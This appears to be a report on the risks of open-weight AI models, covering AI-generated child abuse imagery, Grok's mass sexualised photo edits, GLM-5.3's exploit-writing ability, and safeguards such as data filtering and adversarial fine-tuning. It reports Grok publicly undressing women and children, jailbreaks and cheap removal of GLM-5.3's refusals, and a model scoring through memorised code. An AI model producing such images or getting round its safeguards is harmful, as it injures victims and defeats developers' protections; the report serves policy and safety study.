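Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation likewise calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make such images. The foundation is a British charity that searches for abuse material online and works to remove it.

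Many of the images show real children. Some are survivors whose abuse ended years ago, and analysts can often tell that such an image is synthetic only because they know the child and that the scene never happened. New images give survivors more reason to fear being recognised. In a 2017 Canadian survey that the foundation cites, nearly 70% of survivors said they constantly feared that someone who had seen images of their abuse would recognise them.

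In the first half of 2026, the foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, 40% more than in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts include an image in the total only if it is so realistic that UK law treats it as a photograph, and they list cartoons and drawings separately. Some offenders produce large sets of images of one child, so the total isn't a count of victims. In 2025 AI images made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation recorded.

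The trend is less smooth than the 40% suggests. The foundation also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Images and videos together came to 8,029, a rise of 14% according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies about 7,000 still images in 2024, so if the foundation counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records that reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491 over the same period. One report can lead to a single image or a large collection, which may be why the number of reports and the number of still images moved in opposite directions, but the jump in videos is much too large to explain this way.

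These figures cover only what analysts can find. The foundation believes a substantial share of the material stays on private devices or moves through encrypted networks, where its analysts can't look.

In the first half of 2026, a British removal service received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

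### Safeguards around the open generators

Developers can try to keep abuse images out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe this as a widely accepted way to make models safer, but say that even blocking websites full of adult content is not yet standard practice. It is uncertain how well filtering works for image generators, because a model can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures, and someone can later fine-tune it on the material its developer left out. The best results Casper and colleagues cite come from removing technical knowledge from language models, which is a different problem. Filtering also doesn't change the older generators already in circulation.

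Model-sharing sites can delete derivative models made for abuse, but this mainly hinders casual users. Offenders trade copies elsewhere. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 such models on one dark-web forum.

The sharing sites don't always use the control they have. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested image-editing tools hosted on Hugging Face. Seven of the nine most popular undressed a woman on request, and only 3% of the tools it audited had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Hugging Face could filter the requests or switch the tools off, because it runs them on its own machines.

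App stores and payment companies can make abuse harder to sell. The European Commission says app stores are often the main route to "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. It asked Apple and Google about such tools in an inquiry described in SCL's *European Commission scrutinises child protection protocols under Digital Services Act*, and asked again in December 2026.

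Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want European law to go further and require app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They argue that the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites. A site that hides its owner still needs a way to collect money, so payment rules might work even when regulators cannot contact the owner. But such rules do little to stop people who share images for free, and the foundation quotes one seller who accepts only cryptocurrency. It is unclear how much payment rules have reduced the trade.

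They searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. That category is broad. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages with a link to an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait, which encourages visitors to make an image but doesn't prove that anyone did.

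Detection works on images that someone has already found. The Internet Watch Foundation gives companies a list of hashes, digital fingerprints computed from known abuse images, so that a service can recognise a copy when a user uploads it. The foundation added 317,101 images and videos to the list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The method works for both photographs and AI images, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list, and generators can produce new images faster than analysts can review them. A temporary EU rule permits companies to search for abuse material voluntarily until April 2028.

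Criminal law increasingly covers the tools as well as the images. Britain has outlawed adapting generators to make abuse images and distributing the adapted models, with penalties of up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament in March, so the half-year figures can't show much about its effect. In June 2026 EU negotiators agreed on similar offences, which still needed formal adoption in December. The United States had no federal law explicitly against the generators when the foundation reviewed the law in March. US prosecutors can charge people who produce such images, but one federal court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of synthetic ones.

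In 2024 thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated on Telegram in South Korea, involving more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military. The government made it a crime to possess or view them and raised the sentences for making and sharing them to seven years. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Police could therefore catch offenders without central control over the models, but they are much more likely to find someone who shares images with classmates than someone who makes them in private and keeps them.

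Laws against the images can also obstruct safety testing, because a tester who produces one may have committed a crime. Britain is therefore allowing approved bodies, such as the foundation, to test whether models can produce such images. Companies still have no legal duty to run these tests before releasing a model.

### Grok's image edits

The foundation's analysts have seen offenders on dark-web forums warn each other against hosted models, including Grok's image generator. Some forums ban members who try to use such models. The offenders fear that a provider will keep records that could identify them. This is good evidence that monitoring deters some of the worst users, but these users could use open models instead.

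Many of Grok's users had no such fear. On 29 December 2025 the social network X, which Musk also controls, introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that people flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

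The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. That rate implies about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to show children.

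For a sample of this size, chance alone would shift the 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is rougher, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Chance could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Sorting mistakes could matter more, since software may misjudge a person's age or what counts as sexualised. Some images also showed willing subjects, such as Musk's picture of himself. But the scale is not in serious doubt, because *The New York Times* made a separate estimate from X's data, and both it and the nonprofit estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

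The 23,000 figure for Grok and the Internet Watch Foundation's 6,310 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that Grok produced more child abuse material in 11 days than open models did in six months. The foundation's count covers only images that its analysts could find, and they judged each one against the criminal law. The Grok figure extrapolates from a sample to a complete total and uses a looser definition, which may include a child in a bikini.

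xAI could have prevented most of this. It could have made Grok refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs, checked each finished picture with a classifier before posting it, or switched the feature off. Stan notes that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse requests of this kind, so blocking them is feasible in a popular product. At the estimated average rate, every day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images.

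The company acted in two steps, on 9 and 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. It first limited the feature to paying users, but people without a subscription could still edit images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). It then added technical limits on undressing people, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to do it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The published estimates end before either change, so they don't show how far the numbers fell.

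Governments had put a lot of pressure on the company by then. Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* reports that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting and shameful", and that further restrictions followed. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, although bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits may also have contributed.

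The European Commission also opened an investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the act applied to Grok because X had built it into a platform. It would not apply to a separate app or website that only undresses people in images.

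### The EU ban on nudification tools

The outrage over Grok led the EU to fill that gap. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that legislators agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes. The ban became part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and began to apply on 2 December.

It covers realistic sexual or intimate material about an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent, and all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system in the EU to make either. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, the international association of abuse hotlines, a provider breaks the rules on CSAM by offering either a system intended to produce it or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without significant technical modification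 and lacks adequate safeguards. Grok would very probably have met the second description in January, when it edited children's photographs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban's effect on open-weight generators is harder to predict. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its other duties, but not from this ban. Alexandersson's Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026) concludes that someone who adapts a lawful open model to undress people and offers it as a finished system can fall under the ban. It is less clear whether someone who only shares the weights does.

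Many cases may depend on the meaning of "significant technical modification". If a developer publishes a generator with a filter that users can delete in a minute, a regulator could call the safeguard inadequate, and the developer could reply that users had modified the system. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" sites that link to undressing tools without running them.

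*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that generative AI systems already on the EU market in August also had until 2 December to start marking their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. These marks could help platforms find synthetic images, but someone running a private copy of a model can often leave them out.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Austrian Green politician Lena Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge a law, though, and regulators may still fine the sites or persuade others to cut them off.

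### One company and many copies

The same man controlled both Grok and X, and the images were public, so X hardly needed special monitoring to notice what outside researchers could count. Neither central control nor public visibility protected anyone until the company decided to act. Central control had also helped to cause the harm, because one product decision put the tool in front of X's users all at once, and they didn't have to find or install anything.

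Once the company did act, it could change the service for everyone within days, which nobody can do with the modified open-weight generators. Police, model-sharing sites and hotlines can each remove some of the material or catch some of the people, but the models keep working on private machines. Perfect safeguards at every provider would have little effect on the offenders the foundation watches, since they already avoid hosted models.

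Stricter hosted services and app stores could still prevent a lot of abuse by less determined people. Someone who types a request under a classmate's photograph may not bother to install and run a model. Nobody knows how many would give up and how many would go to a nudification website instead, but the 38 million visits in October suggest that these websites are easy enough to find. Closing them takes longer than changing Grok did, because regulators have to find and pursue each owner. Only one of the ten leading sites seemed to have gone by 2 December, and it operated under Estonian law, within the EU's reach.

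## GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with hacking ability

Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 could help hackers before it published the model's weights. The Beijing company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen the safeguards. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. By that time, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their best hacking models only to vetted defenders. The release is therefore a test of how much such restrictions achieve when another developer publishes a model with similar abilities.

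### The two-week delay

Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that a small group of partners would get access first. Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users through a trusted-access programme. It also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before.

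The delay applied only to the weights. In the meantime, according to SemiAnalysis, people could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API and coding products. Z.ai could screen these users, but not the people who later downloaded the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic require. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, has since recorded 410,074 downloads in one month and lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

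According to the same page, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. The growth can't have been a complete surprise, because the company had the model practise cybersecurity tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A rule based only on a model's size or the cost of its initial training would have treated GLM-5.3 and its much weaker predecessor alike.

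### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended. GLM-5.3 is closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at writing exploits. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can identify flaws in code and confirm that they are real, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, up from 39 for GLM-5.2, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

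The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On ExploitBench, CAISI gave it about 9.8 points out of 16, counting the best of three attempts at each task. Z.ai's 54.4% equals about 8.7 points.

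Twelve days later Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On 100 tasks taken from open-source software, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

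An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour on the task personally. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic had an interest in these results because it competes with Z.ai and had already argued that open weights may be riskier. But CAISI's assessment is consistent with them. The choice of comparison matters more than this conflict of interest, because Mythos Preview was nearly five months old when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Z.ai's own figures show its model well behind Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June.

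### How a test can miss an ability

When Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 known flaws in V8, the model averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, less than GLM-5.2. The institute then found in the logs that the model had never submitted any code for scoring on 32 of the tasks. It changed three settings that governed how the testing software handled the model's reasoning and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The whole run cost about $680, or $17 a task, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

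If the institute had stopped after the first run, it might have told the public that the new model was nearly harmless. As the institute points out, a low score on an open-weight model is weak evidence of safety, because attackers can keep changing the settings and tools for as long as they like. The institute also warns against reading too much into the high score, because it tested V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser, and the model may have seen published analyses of these flaws during training.

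Memorisation can inflate results in such tests. The security research company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted change. Memorisation helps much less with a company's private software, so the results may overstate what an attacker could find there. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code in this way.

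Irregular also ran 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, set up new routes through the network and repaired its own scripts when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

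GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, which caused much alarm when it was released a month earlier, in July, and has almost four times as many weights. By this measure at least, GLM-5.3 was the more dangerous release. The British and American government institutes tested K3 together and published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before K3's weights came out. On ExploitBench, K3 did not get as far as running its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

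### How well the safeguards held

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of the difference is probably due to the filters that Anthropic runs around Claude, which a downloaded model doesn't have.

Irregular used the weights as Z.ai had released them, and the model refused none of the attack tasks. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI had already said that the model might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards (NIST, 2026).

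Z.ai's two weeks of extra work therefore left little protection in the weights. The delay may still have helped by giving defenders advance notice of the model.

### Attacks and defence since the release

There is little evidence of what people have done with GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, says that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

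It does weaken predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time to discover and investigate a break-in. Victims also rarely learn which model an attacker used, and Hugging Face found out which one in July only because OpenAI came forward. Japan's institute mentions a report of attackers who installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers, but 日本時事新聞 does not name the model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, predicts that criminals will manage teams of hacking agents on private machines. Anthropic has already caught attackers working in a similar way on its own service.

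Defensive use is better documented, but most of it took place before the release. Z.ai and its partners, including Tsinghua University and several Chinese security firms, found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says that 1,097 were of medium or high severity and that some were about 40 years old. VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* also reports a serious flaw in the coding tool Cursor. Because Z.ai still controlled the model at the time, these discoveries show how useful the model can be to defenders, but not that defenders needed the weights.

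Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). There seems to be no public count of the flaws outside users have found or fixed with GLM-5.3 since it became available to download.

### Measuring the capability lag

Evaluators measure a capability lag by giving an open-weight model a set of tasks, finding the first closed model that did equally well, and counting the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute did this in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 was public, and concluded in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cybersecurity. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

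The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The longer figure comes from simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. One of the networks has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute gives the network comparison less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

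CAISI likewise placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research group that combines tests of many abilities into one index, finds open-weight models have been four months behind overall since January 2026.

No one could predict from these figures how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview, because it was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The UK institute warned in July that open-weight models might not make a similar advance. Yet in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 came close to doing so in under five months, at least in writing exploits.

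Downloadable models seem to take longer to catch up with closed ones on longer attacks. Irregular says GLM-5.3's progress resembles what it first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. This rough comparison suggests a lag of about eight months. The lag therefore depends on which attacks a defender is worried about. A company with an unpatched browser has less time to prepare than one that relies on several layers of defence inside its network.

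### What distillation can and can't speed up

Distillation may shorten the lag. A developer sends many problems to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Because the weaker model learns from worked solutions, its developer avoids much of the trial and error that went into training the stronger one.

The method works best for skills that every user of the stronger model can access. If a provider blocks requests for exploits, its public service produces few exploits to copy. If only vetted organisations can use the model, a competitor will struggle to collect any answers. Restricting access can therefore protect a model's lead as well as keep attackers from using it.

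But a developer can also train a model to hack without distilling another model. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a model can try many approaches and learn from the ones that succeed. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to this kind of training on longer and more varied tasks. If that is the main explanation, even perfect enforcement against distillation would have delayed GLM-5.3 very little.

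### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and started Project Glasswing the same day (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). The project gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can repair important software before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Participants have found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The number that the software's owners have fixed matters more for safety, but no comparable count seems to be public.

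OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published four days before Z.ai's announcement, describes two levels of access in the company's programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol so that they can analyse malicious software or investigate a break-in. Sol still refuses most requests for advanced attack techniques. Daybreak Red gives specialists who test systems by attacking them with permission access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

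OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them. Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2% under Daybreak Blue, so removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests.

Both levels require identity checks and a legal declaration about how the applicant will use the model, and OpenAI monitors what approved users do. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in, which makes a stolen account harder to use. These checks reduce the risk of misuse but can't remove it, because an approved user may turn dishonest.

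With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. It also found at least five flaws in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database and two in V8. The only fix OpenAI names is Google's, for one of the V8 flaws. OpenAI says it is working with the owners of the other software.

A raw count of discoveries can exaggerate the benefit. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which people checked 759 program crashes and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. If a maintainer receives hundreds of reports, sorting them may take longer than the AI needed to write them.

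### How much time restriction buys

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *The Defender's Window* that companies should hurry to secure their systems, because he expected the release of a powerful open-weight model at the end of August to make attacks considerably easier. He explained that OpenAI began giving its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders so that they would have an advantage over attackers. He urged companies to let AI agents search their own systems first, starting with anything reachable from the internet, and to have the agents write and test the repairs too. He thinks AI may favour defenders in the longer run, because models could learn to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that a program is secure.

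The sequence of releases supports the claim that restriction gives defenders time. Between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, selected defenders had nearly five months with a hacking ability that the public could not get from a downloadable model. Z.ai would have needed time to catch up in any case, but restriction kept the ability away from most attackers in the meantime.

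The value of those months depends on how quickly people repair software. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws when a restricted model appears, and fix half of the remaining ones every three months. About 4,000 flaws would be left after four months, and 2,500 after six. Shortening the head start from six months to four would therefore leave attackers with about 1,500 more flaws to use.

Faster repairs help more than a longer lag. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every six weeks, about 16% would remain after four months. At the original speed, 20% would remain after seven months, and Z.ai's two-week delay would have been enough to fix about 10%.

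In practice, defenders are worse off than in this example. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and customers may install a repair long after the software company publishes it. Chmura expects attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase, and ExploitBench measures the ability to turn known flaws into exploits. Defenders also keep finding new flaws as models improve, so there are always some left to fix. But they can fix the most dangerous ones first, which makes the early months especially valuable.

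A commentary on Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. The past months support the prediction that bad actors will eventually get any single ability. But securing those systems takes time, and the commentary gives little reason to give up the few extra months that restricting a model can provide. A permanent restriction on Mythos Preview, however, protects much less now than it did in April, because an attacker can download a model that writes exploits almost as often.

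### Defenders outside the programmes

Vetting also keeps out people who would use the models well. When the US government let Mythos 5 return in June, it approved only about 100 American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. A volunteer who maintains a small program used in thousands of products, or a security team in a poorer country, had little chance of approval.

Z.ai's main argument for openness was that advanced defensive tools should not belong to a few closed providers. It promised an "Open Source Shield" initiative to check selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. Price is also part of the argument. The UK institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the older Claude models it resembled.

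Smaller defenders can still improve their security without the restricted models. Brockman used the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour or so. Most small organisations have ordinary weaknesses like his, such as outdated software and wrong settings, and don't need a model that can take over a browser. Daybreak also accepts individuals, although they have to apply and wait for approval.

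GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and needs far more computing power than an ordinary office has, so many small teams would have to use it through Z.ai or an inference host. Cheap hosted access with quick vetting would give them most of the benefit of the download without giving every attacker a permanent copy. The download matters most to well-equipped defenders who can't depend on a provider, either because a foreign government might cut them off or because, like Hugging Face, they have to work with malicious code that providers' filters reject.

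## Safeguards built into the weights

Z.ai's extra safety work on GLM-5.3 left little protection in the published weights. This fits a premise of the case for central control, that whoever holds a model's weights can undo the safety its developer trained into it. For refusals the evidence is strong. Some developers try to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning able to survive hostile fine-tuning, and they often report that their models hold out against thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack such methods, the best last only several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has read a small batch of text.)

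These methods are meant to suppress something the model already knows. Researchers have had better results by preventing the model from learning it, or by confining it to a part of the network that the developer can remove before publishing the weights.

### A model that never read the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, leaving out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

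The team built a two-stage filter. The first stage looked for technical terms taken from about 24,000 documents on relevant biology and let through any document with hardly any of them, which was over 90% of the total. The second stage, a small classifier, read the remaining documents and separated the worrying ones from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. Because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, it skipped the classifier for the main body of training text and removed everything the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the documents.

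To test what the filtered models had not learned, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as modifying viruses. The questions cover facts that are fairly harmless themselves but bring someone closer to knowing dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where guessing should score 25%, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, but they did about as well on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

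The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This matters because businesses often fine-tune models for innocent reasons.

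The team also mixed false biology into the training text, hoping that a model trained on falsehoods would be harder to correct than one that merely lacked the information, but found no convincing benefit. Sometimes the false documents even raised the model's score, perhaps by making it more familiar with the subject.

The models were small and fairly weak, with no conversational training, and a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Still, the experiment is good evidence that some safeguards in the weights are much harder to undo than refusals.

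### When someone supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer using the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models also did well when given the summaries. An agent that can search the web might therefore find much of what its developer left out of the training data.

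It is uncertain how much giving the model a search tool would help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model this tool can also use it directly. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field might also search it badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

The team partly closed the gap with circuit breaking, further training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Models with both protections mostly failed to use the passages they were given. However, no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the passages and fine-tuned the model. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences, but advise developers not to rely on it alone.

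The same weakness can be useful for a hosted model. A provider could serve everyone a model that lacks the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for users it has vetted.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Filtering gives an attacker less to work with, but a developer still needs to know how dangerous others could make the model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out by making the model as dangerous as it could.

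Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of a few million dollars, but could not have trained a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools, and first made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests. They then trained one copy to do as well as possible on biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

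They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological threat.

The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On other tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The version retrained for hacking improved only slightly, and none of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

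According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might increase the biological abilities available in open models, but only slightly, and OpenAI published the weights.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so its comparison probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But it may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because OpenAI's training sets were fairly small and it did not try putting back the documents it had filtered out. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

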